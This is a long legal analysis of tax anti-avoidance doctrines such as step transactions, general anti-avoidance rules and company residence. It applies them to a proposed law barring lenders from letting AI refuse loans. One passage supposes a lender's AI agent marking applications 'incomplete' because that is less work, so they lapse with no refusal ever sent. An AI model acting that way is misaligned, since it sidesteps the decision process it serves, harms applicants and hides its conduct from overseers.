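An adviser who adds uncertainty to a scheme may not prevent a court from treating its steps as one transaction. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), a scheme depended on two options over government bonds that would cancel each other out. The parties chose a price that left a small chance that only one option would be exercised. According to Taxation (2004), the Lords still treated the scheme as one transaction because the parties had created that chance deliberately and for no commercial reason.

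The taxpayer won in the House of Lords in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004). A Barclays company had paid about £91 million for a gas pipeline under the Irish Sea, leased it back to the seller and claimed tax relief for its depreciation. The tax authority objected that the money had gone round in a circle, since the seller had to leave it on deposit. But the company qualified for the relief because the statute required only that the buyer had spent money on equipment for its trade and owned the equipment as a result. What the seller did with the money was irrelevant.

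*Mawson* confirmed that *Ramsay* was a way of reading statutes. A separate rule against steps with no commercial purpose would have let judges require such a purpose in every tax law, even where Parliament had left that condition out. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in *Mawson*, wrote in 2005 of "the illegitimacy of rules of general application". Tax Research UK's *Could Barclays deliver what Lord Hoffman tried to kill* (2012), a critical blog post, quotes him and argues that *Mawson* ended the *Ramsay* doctrine.

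In *Altrad Services Ltd v HMRC* (2024), two companies had sold scaffolding, dairy machinery and other equipment to a bank, leased it back for three or four weeks and then bought it again. They planned to increase the spending on which they could claim tax relief, at no cost except fees. The Court of Appeal asked whether the statute, "construed purposively", applied to the facts "viewed realistically", and held that the companies had never ceased to own the equipment. This method is not very predictable. A first tribunal had ruled against the companies, and a second had ruled for them while admitting that some readers would find its decision surprising.

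### Steps that never happened

American courts may combine the steps of a transaction, but they generally may not add steps that never happened. In *Esmark* (1988), a company wanted to dispose of its energy business and buy back many of its own shares. The oil company Mobil bought the shares from the public and exchanged them for the energy business. The tax authority wanted to treat this as a cash sale of the business to Mobil followed by a share buy-back, which would have produced a taxable gain of about $453 million.

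The Tax Court rejected the government's version of the transaction. In its opinion, which Tax Notes reproduces, the court accepted that Mobil's purchase was part of an overall plan, but held that a plan alone was not enough to justify that version. The company had three equally direct ways to reach its goals, each with two steps, and was free to choose the one with the least tax. The court also objected that the government's version "does not simply combine steps; it invents new ones".

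A similar limit would protect an honest lender. Suppose its model only summarises each application, and officers then read the file and decide. An inspector may ask whether the summaries are slanted, but should not pretend that the model recommended a decision. The limit would also stop the lender from claiming that its managers considered a particular applicant when they set the cut-off, months before that person applied.

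### The score, the cut-off and the letter

No court has used these tests to decide who refused a loan, so the results below rest on analogy. They cover four versions of the lender, which is not allowed to let an AI refuse applications.

| How the lender works | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends a refusal to everyone below the cut-off | Unclear | Joined | Joined |
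| An officer may reverse a refusal but, as the lender planned, almost never does | Separate | Joined | Joined |
| The same, but the lender also uses the score to set interest rates | Separate | Unclear | Joined |
| The lender meant its officers to decide, but over two years they slipped into confirming everything | Separate | Joined | Separate |

The binding commitment test gives an odd result even in the first version. The lender has no legal obligation to send the letter, so on a strict reading the steps are separate. Yet the software will send the letter unless someone intervenes, whereas a company bound by a contract can break it and pay damages. If "binding" means that nothing will interrupt the process, the steps count as one transaction.

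In the second version, the lender escapes this test by giving one officer a power that the officer rarely uses. The reasoning in *Scottish Provident* would be harder to escape. If a lender tells its officer to reverse one refusal a week, it creates a small uncertainty only because of the rule, and an inspector could disregard that uncertainty.

The result of the interdependence test depends on whether the steps have other purposes. A score that the lender produces only to refuse people is fruitless without the later steps. If the lender also uses it to set interest rates, the score has its own use, although the refusal letter still makes no sense without it. A lender could exploit this by finding a minor second use for every score. A more practical question, from the *McDonald's* case, is whether the lender would have set up the scoring if refusals could not follow from it.

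The last version is probably the most worrying, because it can happen without bad intentions. Like the Penrods, the lender did not plan the later step when it took the first. The end result test would keep the steps separate, even though the lender treats its applicants exactly as it would have if it had planned everything. An inspector could set a date by which the managers must have known what was happening, and test their intention from then on. Tax courts have less need to do this, since most tax schemes end within weeks or months, while a lender repeats the same steps every day.

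Combining the steps also settles less here than it does in tax. After combining them, a tax court usually knows who the taxpayer is and what the taxpayer ended up with. Once an inspector has combined the score, the cut-off, the officer's approval and the letter, the lender can no longer say that nobody refused the loan, but it can still say that a human refused it.

### AI agents in several firms

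Splitting a decision into steps is harder to challenge when different firms carry out the steps. Suppose one firm's AI agent checks an applicant's income, another firm's agent estimates the risk of fraud, and a third values the house. The lender's own agent collects the reports and marks the file "incomplete", and the application lapses after 30 days without anyone having sent a refusal.

The firms' contracts oblige them only to deliver reports, so they have no binding commitment to any outcome. The interdependence test probably isn't met either. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* (2010), a family company had given a buyer options on three parcels of land, and the court treated the sales as separate because the buyer could have exercised any option without the others. A firm that sells the same kind of valuation to fifty lenders is in a similar position, because its work keeps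 its value whatever happens to one file.

The end result test works better if the lender designed the process so that unwanted applications would lapse. In *Penrod*, the court focused on Jack's intentions because he had negotiated for the whole group. An inspector could likewise focus on the intentions of the firm that put the parts together and ignore those of the valuation firm.

But perhaps nobody designed it. The lender's agent may have begun marking files incomplete because this took less work than resolving conflicts between the reports. The inspector would then find a pattern in the logs but no human plan behind it. The law could treat the agent's stored plan as the intention, though that stretches a test that courts built around what people wanted. A simpler rule would make the lender responsible for what happens to every applicant, however many firms contribute.

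### One policy and a million refusals

Suppose instead that a lender's committee decides to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed half of their income, and a computer applies this rule to a million applications. The lender would want the steps joined, because the series then begins with a human decision. Taxpayers sometimes want the same thing. Both the shareholders in *Gordon* and the McDonald's companies asked courts to combine steps that the tax authority wanted to keep apart.

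The lender has a good case that its committee made the decisions if the rule leaves nothing for the machine to judge. Anyone with a pocket calculator would get the same million answers, and the committee could understand what it was choosing. The machine would only apply the committee's rule, as a speed camera applies a speed limit that someone else set. This may still fall short of what the legislature wanted if the aim was to give each applicant a person who could listen to their explanation.

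A cut-off of 600 is different when a model has learned to calculate the score, because the committee has decided how strict to be but the model decides who falls below 600. Suppose the lender replaces the model and keeps the cut-off, and 30,000 of the million applicants would now be refused a loan instead of getting one. No human chose that change for any of them, and most of the committee might not hear of it.

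### Choosing the unit

All these answers depend on where the series begins and ends. An inspector who goes back far enough will always find a human decision, because managers chose the cut-off and directors bought the model. But the inspector will find no refusal by looking at the number, the policy and the letter separately. The lender can argue for whichever view suits it.

None of the three tests settles this, because a court needs a list of steps before it can apply any of them. The end result test is the clearest example of this circularity, because the inspector must already have a view about what the decision was to say which result counts. If the result is one person's refusal, the unit is one application, but if it is a loan book with defaults below 2%, the individual refusals are details of a plan that humans chose.

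The interdependence test comes closest to an answer, because an inspector can remove one step and check whether the others still have a use. But the series has no natural end, because the letter is fruitless without the score, the score without the model, and the model without the directors who paid for it.

Tax courts face the same difficulty. In *Liberty Global*, the majority judged four steps together, while the dissenting judge took them one by one. The law firm Steptoe lists how to identify the relevant transaction as an open question. But tax law often supplies a boundary from outside the doctrine, as the tax year did in *Gordon*. Another boundary is the point at which the parties began arranging matters for a particular outcome. A Federal Election Commission (FEC) document, from an election-finance case in which officials argued over the doctrine, explains the starting point in *Associated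 Wholesale Grocers* this way.

The wording of a limit on AI decisions probably sets the best boundary, if it is read as British courts now read tax statutes. The Court of Appeal in *Altrad* relied on *Rossendale*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling about landlords who leased empty buildings to shell companies. A local property tax fell on "the person entitled to possession", and the leases gave the shell companies that right on paper. The Supreme Court held that the phrase meant someone with a real and practical ability to occupy the building or let others in. The shell companies had no such ability, so the landlords still owed the tax. The judges did not need to ignore the leases or rely on the landlords' motive.

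Read in the same way, "refusing a loan" would mean having the practical ability to say yes or no to a particular applicant. The series of steps would begin when the application arrives and end when the applicant learns the outcome. It would not include the committee's meeting, because nobody there could say yes or no to a person who had not yet applied. The score and the officer's part would both be included, and the inspector would have to find out whether the officer could really have said yes.

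This approach replaces an argument about units with one about the law's purpose, on which judges also disagree, as *Altrad* shows. But the lender cannot change the law's purpose by redrawing its flow chart. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint that its reading was too uncertain. Ordinary cases remain easy under that reading, and legal certainty does not require judges to guarantee that avoidance schemes will work. Courts can also define the unit more narrowly, as the EU's highest court did in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself be a decision.

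This solution works because a loan has an applicant, and the proposed waiting period for new AI models involves nobody in that position. If the unit is the whole next model, its developer can say that human engineers decided to build it. If the unit is a single remark that leads an engineer to drop an experiment, it hardly looks like building a model. The drafters would have to specify whether the unit is a remark, an experiment or a training run, because the step transaction tests don't determine which to use.

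## General anti-avoidance rules and the test of purpose

The judges in *Mawson* would not invent a general rule against tax avoidance, but the British Parliament enacted one in 2013. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statute that lets the tax authority cancel a tax benefit obtained by abusing the law's purpose. The authority normally needs it only when the taxpayer has followed the text of every other rule. A law that limits AI decisions could contain a similar clause to cover lenders whose paperwork is in order.

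### The parts of a GAAR

Arnold (2019), in *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries*, a United Nations guide to drafting such rules, finds three conditions in most of them:

1. The arrangement produces a tax benefit.
2. Obtaining that benefit was the sole purpose of the arrangement, its main purpose or one of its main purposes.
3. The benefit defeats the purpose of the provisions on which the taxpayer relied.

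Drafters define "arrangement" as widely as they can. The definition usually covers informal understandings and series of steps, so a taxpayer gains nothing by leaving an obligation out of the contract. A benefit is a saving compared with what the taxpayer would have owed under some other course of action. The second condition protects businesses that save tax only incidentally, and the third protects legitimate planning, such as paying into a pension for the tax relief.

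Arnold points out a risk in the third condition. A GAAR matters only when an arrangement complies with the words of every other provision. If judges infer the purpose of those provisions from their literal words alone, they will find that the arrangement fits the purpose too, and the GAAR will never apply.

### Four versions of the test

Canadian courts ask whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer obtained it through an "avoidance transaction", and whether the result misuses or abuses the law. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) concerned the third question. A drug research company in financial trouble had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax credits, but too little income to use them. If another firm had acquired control, meaning a majority of the voting shares, the company could have carried the losses forward only by staying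 in a similar business. The investment firm Matco therefore signed an agreement that gave it great influence over the company without a majority. Matco found a fund manager that used the company to raise money from the public and turned the company into an investment business. The company then claimed nearly $65 million of the losses and credits over four years.

The Court upheld the tax authority's refusal of the deductions by seven votes to one. It held that Matco had gained the "functional equivalent" of control, and that the law was meant to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses against income from another business. A GAAR would serve no purpose if complying with a specific rule were always enough, though the company could fairly complain that the Court had changed a rule Parliament had made easy to check. According to EY, an accounting firm, Parliament has since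 added a specific rule against this kind of planning.

Canada's rule became stricter in 2024. Doane Grant Thornton's *What does Bill C-59 mean for you or your business?* explains that a transaction previously escaped the rule if the taxpayer undertook it primarily for genuine non-tax purposes. The rule now applies if one of the transaction's main purposes was to obtain the tax benefit. A serious lack of economic substance now also tends to indicate abuse. Canadian Lawyer's *Proactive approach needed for ‘huge change’ coming to GAAR tax law* gives some signs of this lack, such as money that moves in a circle or a tax benefit larger than the expected return from the deal itself.

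The British purpose test is also easy to meet, since a tax advantage need only be one of the main purposes. The rule then applies only if the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who considers an arrangement unreasonable must still ask whether other people could reasonably disagree, and if they could, the taxpayer wins. Under the statute, relevant factors include the policy behind the tax provisions, any contrived or abnormal steps, and any attempt to exploit a gap. An advisory panel gives opinions on individual arrangements. This test might have helped the company in *Deans Knight*, because the first judge to hear the case found no abuse.

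Australia's rule, Part IVA, applies only if someone took part in a scheme for the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit. It has no separate condition about abuse. Arnold considers rules of this kind risky because a court has no legal ground to stop the tax authority from applying them to a harmless transaction that meets the purpose test.

The fourth version applies to tax treaties, which divide the right to tax between countries. Companies sometimes set up a subsidiary in a country only to benefit from its treaties. The UN and OECD added the principal purpose test to their model treaties in 2017. Under this test, a country can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The country must still grant the benefit if doing so would fit the object and purpose of the treaty.

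| Rule | Purpose required | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, since 2024 | One of the main purposes | The result misuses or abuses the law |
| United Kingdom | The main purpose or one of them | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable |
| Australia | The sole or dominant purpose | None |
| Model tax treaties | One of the principal purposes | The benefit does not fit the treaty's object |

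### One transaction under three purpose tests

Suppose a large furniture company moves its delivery vans into a new subsidiary. The subsidiary qualifies for a low tax rate intended for small firms, which saves $400,000 a year. The move also saves $300,000 a year through cheaper insurance and another $300,000 through simpler management. These figures make the tests easier to compare, though no court would weigh purposes by such neat sums.

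The company is safe under a "sole purpose" test because it had two reasons besides saving tax. Almost any adviser could find a client at least one such reason.

Under a "dominant purpose" test, the result depends on whether a court compares tax with each commercial purpose separately or with all of them together. Arnold uses the same proportions, 40% for tax and 30% for each of two commercial purposes, and concludes that tax is the main purpose because it outweighs each of the others. But Arnold also says that authorities and courts usually weigh tax against the commercial purposes as a group. The company would then have $600,000 of commercial reasons against $400,000 of tax, and the anti-avoidance rule would not apply.

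Under a "one of the main purposes" test, the anti-avoidance rule applies to the company. The company would fall outside the rule only if the tax saving were incidental, say $10,000 a year.

The widest test catches much ordinary business, because companies nearly always consider tax when they plan a large deal. The condition about the law's object therefore has to separate acceptable planning from abuse. A large company that splits itself up to get a rate for small firms probably defeats the object of that rate. If it had saved the same $400,000 by buying electric vans that Parliament wanted to subsidise, the purpose test would still catch it, but there would be no abuse.

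Arnold uses loans to illustrate another weakness of a "dominant purpose" test. A company can argue that it borrowed mainly to raise money, even if it arranged the loan to produce excessive tax deductions.

### How courts infer purpose

Most GAARs tell courts to infer purpose from the circumstances, because taxpayers can always describe a respectable motive. Australian law lists eight factors to consider, and McCormack explains in *Australian Federal Court delivers important judgment on anti-avoidance provisions* that it does not allow an enquiry into anyone's subjective motive.

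In *Hilton International Australia Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation (No 2)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia went through all eight factors: how the taxpayer carried out the scheme, its form and substance, its timing and length, its tax result, changes in the taxpayer's finances, changes in the finances of connected people, any other consequences, and the connections between those involved.

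In 2015 the Hilton group sold a hotel in Sydney by selling the company that owned it. The buyer paid about A$29 million for the company's single share and about A$420 million to clear its debt to another Hilton company. The debt repayment was not taxable, so the group declared a gain of about A$21 million. The tax office said the gain should have been A$173.3 million.

The judge agreed with the tax office in September 2026. The Hilton group had in form sold a company with large debts for a low price, but in substance it had sold a valuable hotel and kept a long contract to manage it. Hilton argued that the structure had commercial advantages. *Commissioner of Taxation successful in the Federal Court of Australia* (McElwain, Geale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge was not satisfied that those advantages came from the structure. They might have come from Hilton's strong position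 as the seller of a "trophy asset" that many buyers wanted.

An internal memorandum said that the group had structured the sale "for tax reasons". The judge counted this against Hilton but did not treat it as conclusive. The test also involves more than whether the group would have chosen another structure if tax had not mattered. *ATO loss in the Full Federal Court on section 45B*, a commentary from Corrs Chambers Westgarth, similarly reports from another case that taking tax advice does not by itself prove a dominant purpose of avoiding tax.

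An objective test makes it harder for a taxpayer to win by writing a memo that describes the scheme's purpose favourably. But it also makes "purpose" partly a judgement about effects, since several of the eight factors concern what the scheme changed. Two careful judges can infer different purposes from the same circumstances.

### What would have happened otherwise

To decide whether a scheme saved tax, a court needs to know what the taxpayer would have done without it. Arnold would prefer to keep this question simple, because a deduction is plainly a benefit and a dispute about hypothetical transactions may end a case before anyone considers purpose or abuse. The argument for a stricter comparison is that it protects taxpayers from paying tax on a deal that nobody would reasonably have made.

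*The fight about the 2013 Part IVA amendments*, by the international law firm HSF Kramer, explains how Australian law came to depend on this comparison. Courts used to predict what the taxpayer would have done without the scheme, and an alternative became less believable the more tax it would have produced. In *Futuris* (2010), the judge rejected the tax office's alternative because it would have taxed essentially the same gain twice, which the company would never have accepted.

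Parliament responded in 2013 with two other ways to make the comparison. A court may remove the steps of the scheme and tax what is left, or compare the scheme with a reasonable alternative that has similar substance and similar results apart from tax.

The High Court of Australia considered the second of these in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025). Schweppes Australia, an independent bottler, bought drink concentrate from an Australian subsidiary of PepsiCo. Its agreement with the American parent let it use the Pepsi and Mountain Dew brands but did not mention a royalty. Royalties paid to the parent would have been taxable in Australia. The tax office relied partly on the diverted profits tax, a separate charge that uses the same test of benefit as the GAAR. It proposed two alternative agreements, one in which the payments covered everything PepsiCo provided and one in which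 they expressly included a royalty.

PepsiCo won by four votes to three. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo, Inc* (2025), a law firm's guide to the case, explains the majority's reasoning. The majority held that the price of the concentrate covered only the concentrate. The tax office had not disputed that this price was fair, the two sides were unrelated, and PepsiCo had done business without royalties since the early 1900s. The use of the brands was not free either, because Schweppes had made valuable promises in return, including promises to promote the drinks. The majority found that no alternative with a royalty was reasonable, so there was no tax benefit. It added that a taxpayer would only rarely be able to show that no reasonable alternative existed.

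The minority saw one indivisible bargain in which Schweppes paid for both the concentrate and the brands. On that view, part of the money was a royalty regardless of its label, and an agreement with an express royalty was a reasonable alternative.

The majority's best point is that the price was fair, because a hidden royalty should have made the concentrate unusually expensive. The minority replied that the price did not matter if the parties had agreed to a single exchange. Each side decided what the substance of the deal was before comparing it with any alternative, and that decision largely settled the comparison. It also shaped what each side said about purpose. Benefit and purpose are separate conditions in the statute, but they did not work as independent checks in *PepsiCo*. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, expects further argument about how much detail to include when describing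 a scheme, since more detail will reveal more differences from any alternative.

Australian courts have also left open what happens when several alternatives are reasonable and only some of them would have produced more tax. In *Hicks* (December 2025), a case about restructuring a clothing retailer, three appeal judges suggested that a taxpayer needs only one reasonable alternative with no extra tax, according to the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The tax office tried to appeal in the companion case, but the High Court of Australia refused permission on 9 April because the proposed appeal raised no issue of principle (*Commissioner of Taxation v Ierna*, 2026).

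Five months later, the judge in *Hilton* took nearly the opposite view. The judgment held that there is a tax benefit if any reasonable alternative would have produced more taxable income, and that the alternative with the highest income sets the size of the benefit. McElwain and colleagues, whose firm acted for the tax office, accept that this arguably goes further than *PepsiCo* and that courts will have to consider it alongside *Hicks*. The judge also refused to compare the sale with Hilton's preferred alternative, which would have been a tax avoidance scheme too.

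### A clause for the lender

No country is known to have copied a GAAR into a limit on AI decisions. For the law that bars AI from refusing loans, such a clause might read:

1. This section applies to any arrangement, including a series of steps by different firms, whether or not a contract connects them.
2. A lender obtains a delegation benefit if, under the arrangement, an AI system in practice settles refusals that people would have settled under at least one reasonable alternative.
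3. A reasonable alternative is another way for the lender to run a similar lending business. Neither its extra cost nor the practice of other lenders makes it unreasonable by itself. An arrangement that this section would prohibit is not a reasonable alternative.
4. The section applies only if one of the main purposes of the arrangement was to obtain the delegation benefit. Courts must infer purpose from what the lender did and what followed. A wish to comply with the limit does not count against the lender.
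5. The section applies only if the benefit defeats the object of the limit, which is [the legislature states the object here].
6. Where the section applies, the regulator may order the lender to have a person with enough time, information and authority decide the affected applications again.

The benefit in the second paragraph is that the AI keeps decision authority while the lender appears to comply. The model can have the functional equivalent of the power that the law describes without ever signing a letter, just as Matco could without ever holding a majority of the votes.

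The lender would need nine officers to spend ten minutes on each of the 400 daily refusals. It might argue, like the company in *Futuris*, that it would never have hired nine. For that reason, the clause does not let cost alone defeat the comparison. The lender might also argue that it could have advertised a minimum income, so that unsuitable people would not have applied and nobody would have had to refuse them. Under the approach in *Hicks*, that one alternative might be enough for the lender to win. The words "at least one" follow *Hilton* instead, so the alternative with nine officers still counts.

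The reference to other lenders addresses a problem raised by *PepsiCo*, where the majority relied partly on the company's long-standing practice of doing without royalties. If every lender hires one officer to confirm 400 refusals a day, that will soon be standard practice too. Arnold similarly criticizes GAARs that look for "abnormal" arrangements, because a popular avoidance scheme can become normal before the tax authority notices it.

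A "dominant purpose" test would probably miss the lender, because its lending system exists mainly to make profitable loans. A "one of the main purposes" test would catch it if the lender set up the process so that the model would keep deciding refusals. An inspector could use the eight Australian factors to look for evidence, asking who set the target of 400 files, whether that person knew how long a file takes, or whether the officer reports to a manager whose bonus depends on speed. An email saying "we need a person on this for legal reasons" proves little, since an honest lender could send the same one.

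The lender whose officers gradually began confirming everything is a harder case, because it started with no improper purpose. But McCormack notes that Australian courts can judge purpose when someone carries out a scheme as well as when they enter into it. If the managers learned of this and then cut the number of officers because they weren't using the time they had, an inspector could infer a purpose from that decision.

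### What the limit is for

The fifth paragraph will decide many cases, because a lender that uses AI to save time can easily meet the purpose test. Its blank is also the hardest to fill, because people support limits on AI decisions for several reasons, including accuracy, accountability, the dignity of applicants and retained human control, and these reasons do not always lead to the same verdict.

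Suppose an audit finds that the lender's model refuses 20 of every 1,000 people who deserve a loan, while officers who decide alone and spend ten minutes on each file refuse 35. The officer who confirms the model's refusals holds a licence, receives monthly error reports and could lose the licence if the errors go uncorrected. Applicants cannot speak to anyone, and nobody at the lender can now assess an application without the model's score.

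| Object of the limit | Does the arrangement defeat it? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No, because the model makes fewer wrong refusals | Evidence that officers and the model together make fewer still |
| Accountability | Probably not, because the officer has a strong reason to correct errors | The lender agrees to protect the officer from any penalty |
| Dignity | Yes, because nobody listens to the applicant | Applicants can speak to someone who may reverse the refusal |
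| Retained human control | Yes, because the staff could not run the lending without the model | Officers regularly decide some applications without the score |

The remedies also differ. To retain human control, the lender could have a second officer decide 40 of the 400 files each day without seeing the score. At ten minutes each, that would take less than seven hours and keep some people in practice, but it would leave the other 360 applicants with nobody to talk to. A telephone line would help protect applicants' dignity, but the staff might still be unable to work without the model.

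If the legislature does not state the object, courts will have to infer it, as the Canadian judges did in *Deans Knight*, and those judges did not all agree. Listing all four objects would not be enough either, because they can conflict. In this example, nine officers who decided alone would listen to more people but make more mistakes, so the law would have to say which object matters more.

A legislature worried about catching honest lenders could use the British test in the fifth paragraph. The clause would then apply only if nobody could reasonably think the arrangement respected the object of the limit. That would protect lenders that made a defensible choice between accuracy and dignity, but also some that only had a good lawyer describe their choice that way.

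## How tax law determines who makes a company's decisions

Anti-avoidance doctrines help a court establish what a transaction really was, but some other tax rules depend on who made a decision. Where a company is run can determine which country taxes it, so a group can try to save tax by paying directors in a low-tax country to sign whatever somebody at home has decided. Courts have had to distinguish directors who decide from directors who only sign, and they would face much the same problem with the lender's officer.

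### Central management and control

The British test of company residence comes from *De Beers v Howe* (1906). The diamond company argued that it resided only in South Africa, where it was registered and had its mines and head office. But most of the people who governed it lived in England, and at meetings in London they controlled the contracts for selling diamonds, the development of the mines and the use of the profits. Lord Loreburn held that a company resides where its "central management and control actually abides", so De Beers was resident in Britain. The Court of Appeal still used his test as its starting point in *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020).

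The test concerns control at the top of a company. An older case discussed in the High Court of Australia's *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016) involved a company whose manager in Papua ran its rubber plantations, while directors in Sydney controlled its policy and finances. The judge held that central control was in Sydney alone.

In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1960), the constitutions of three Kenyan subsidiaries required directors in Kenya to manage them. In practice those directors did almost nothing, and the parent company's board in London made the important decisions. The House of Lords held that the subsidiaries were resident in Britain, even though their constitutions gave the London board no right to manage them. Viscount Simonds relied on "the solid facts" and pointed out that a company could otherwise escape British tax by writing into its constitution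 that its directors would meet abroad.

### Directors who took advice

Later cases are harder because most boards do meet and sign. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their chain of card shops, and nearly half of the shares belonged to an offshore company owned by their family trusts. On advice from the accountants Price Waterhouse, the offshore company bought a dormant Dutch company, Eulalia, in July 1996. A trust company from the Dutch banking group ABN AMRO became Eulalia's only managing director. Five days later Eulalia agreed to buy the shares for £23.7 million, under a contract drafted by Price Waterhouse and with an interest-free loan from its parent. In October it sold them to an outside buyer for £30.8 million. If Eulalia was resident in Britain, the Woods owed about £12.3 million in tax.

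The tribunal that first heard the case found no evidence that the trust company had considered whether £23.7 million was a sensible price. It held that a real decision requires some minimum information, and that "going through the motions" of signing documents is not enough. A High Court judge reversed this ruling, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), known to lawyers as *Wood v Holden*.

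Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates the decision. Price Waterhouse had expected the trust company to agree, but nobody had dictated its answer, and he thought it improbable that a major bank would take orders from a client's advisers. He also rejected the requirement that a decision be informed, because "[i]ll-informed or ill-advised decisions" by a company's managers are still management decisions. Sir Christopher Staughton stressed that the trust company had the right and the power to refuse, even if it had every incentive to go ahead.

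The evidence that the trust company really decided was much better for the October sale than for the July purchase. Before the sale, the trust company had engaged Price Waterhouse to negotiate for it and had received two written reports and a recommendation to accept. For July, the court relied largely on the signatures, inferring that the trust company's representatives must have decided to sign. That inference is weak, because the High Court judge had accepted that directors might sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are", and that their location would then hardly show where the company resided. Murray, in *Degree of Influence*, argued that the case was wrong and warned practitioners not to treat its facts as a guide to how much influence is safe.

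The court was right, though, that an easy decision is still a decision. The first tribunal said that "[t]o a considerable extent the decision made itself", because Eulalia had strong commercial reasons to accept an offer that suited the other shareholders. A competent director might need only a few minutes to agree that Eulalia should accept.

### Directors who signed what someone else had settled

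The four companies in *Bywater* made their profits by trading shares on the Australian stock exchange. Three claimed that Peter Borgas managed them from Switzerland, where he ran a corporate services business. The fourth, Hua Wang Bank, had directors in Samoa. The trial judge found that Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, secretly controlled all four and made every important decision. The judge said that nothing happened in Switzerland except "the generation of pieces of paper".

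The minutes of two companies showed that their boards seldom met more than once a year apart from annual general meetings, and dealt only with formalities such as adopting the accounts. Bywater itself held no board meetings. The Samoan directors took deposits and made loans on Gould's instructions without knowing anything about the depositors or borrowers, so they had no interest in whether a loan was risky. The judge also rejected Borgas's testimony as untruthful.

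In the High Court of Australia, the companies argued that a board still controls a company when it rubber-stamps an outsider's decisions. On their view, an outsider controls a company only by holding an enforceable right to give its directors orders or by bypassing them completely. The court unanimously rejected this argument. Four of the five judges wrote that an outsider who makes a company's decisions usurps the board's role, even if the directors later meet to carry out those decisions. They also said that courts should not follow *Wood v Holden* if it means that directors need only carry out directions, without actively considering the company's interests.

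Gould's deception made the case easy on its facts. But the judges also reasoned that proper meetings would not have helped, because the directors had acted "without thought". The companies objected that a test based on what directors had in mind would cause uncertainty and more litigation. The High Court of Australia called this exaggerated, since courts already decide whether directors informed themselves properly and what purpose a taxpayer had.

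Hua Wang Bank also made an argument that a lender might use. It said its business was so simple, and each transaction so plainly in its interests, that its directors did not need to think explicitly about each one. The judges called this untenable. The bank had made many transactions over several years, each requiring decisions, and Gould had made all of those decisions.

Constant agreement does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. In *Esquire Nominees*, an Australian case from the 1970s, a trustee company on Norfolk Island followed a tax scheme that mainland accountants had planned in detail. The judge still held that the company was resident on the island for tax purposes, because its directors had accepted that the scheme was good for the trust's beneficiaries and he believed they would have refused to do anything "improper or inadvisable".

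### Directors who checked only that a plan was lawful

The directors in the Development Securities litigation took their work more seriously than Borgas did. In 2004 the accountants PwC devised a plan to increase a British property group's tax losses. Three new Jersey companies would use the group's money to buy assets from the group for more than they were worth. The companies would then become resident in Britain and dispose of the assets at a loss. The group would save about £8 million, but only if the companies were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets.

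Each company's board included three professional directors in Jersey and the group's company secretary. The first board meeting ran from about 11 a.m. to about 4 p.m., with a break for lunch. The directors asked about stamp duty, took legal advice and later noticed a discrepancy in the purchase documents. The three Jersey directors resigned 40 days after the group set up the companies.

The first tribunal found that the parent company had made the decision in Britain. It relied heavily on an administrator's handwritten notes, which recorded discussion of whether the purchases were lawful but not of whether they were a good idea. The notes also referred to an "instruction" from the parent. The formal minutes used the words "after consideration", which the tribunal thought revealed almost nothing about how much the directors had considered. The tribunal accepted that the directors had acted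 properly and knew what they were signing, but it held that checking that a plan is lawful is different from deciding whether to carry it out.

The second tribunal disagreed. It thought the long meeting and the directors' questions showed that they had applied their minds. It also noted that each company had only one shareholder, no employees and no creditors whom the plan would harm. The directors owed their main duty to that shareholder, which wanted the plan, so they would have needed a significant reason to refuse, such as a risk of illegality.

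The Court of Appeal restored the first tribunal's decision in December 2020. According to Proskauer's *Court of Appeal decides that Jersey companies were UK tax resident*, the court held that the second tribunal had misunderstood the importance of the bad price, which had not determined the outcome. Devereux Chambers' *Court of Appeal reinstates First-tier Tax Tribunal’s decision* notes that this was the court's first ruling on company residence since *Wood v Holden*.

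The judgment's value as a precedent is uncertain. The group, which had won the previous round, did not file a respondent's notice asking the appeal court to uphold that result for additional reasons. Hughes and Kanczula (2021), in *Definitely maybe*, think this significantly undermines the judgment as a guide to where the line falls. According to Ross Martin's *Jersey SPV managed and controlled by UK parent*, one of the judges, Lord Justice Nugee, shared the concern that the first tribunal's approach was a "significant departure from the previous case law".

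The second tribunal had a good point that there was little to debate. But the group's benefit was the only reason for the purchases, so the directors could have asked whether the tax plan was likely to work, and they took no advice on that.

### Where advice ends and rubber-stamping begins

In these cases, directors who follow advice still make the decision themselves if they understand the proposal, consider whether the company should accept it and remain free to refuse. Directors rubber-stamp a decision if they carry it out because somebody told them to, even if they first check the paperwork or the law. An outsider can strongly influence directors and confidently expect them to agree while the directors still make the decision.

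British and Australian judges differ slightly on what counts as a decision by a company's board. In its 2020 summary of the law, the Court of Appeal kept the rule that a board can decide without full information, or even in breach of its duties. The Australian judges in *Bywater* expected directors to actively consider the company's interests. A director who skims a contract, sees that it is a share purchase and signs because the adviser seems reliable might therefore have made the decision under the British approach but not under the Australian one.

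Courts rarely have direct evidence of what directors were thinking, so the result can depend on who has to prove what. The Woods had to show that Eulalia was resident abroad. Once they had produced the documents and evidence from their advisers, the judges expected the tax authority to answer with evidence of its own, but it had none that showed control from Britain.

### Control over risk

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts model tax rules, uses two further tests of decision-making. The first helps to divide profit between companies in the same group. Suppose a drug company in Germany signs a contract under which its affiliate in Bermuda bears the risk that a new medicine will fail. If the medicine succeeded, the affiliate would then take most of the profit, which Bermuda would tax lightly or not at all.

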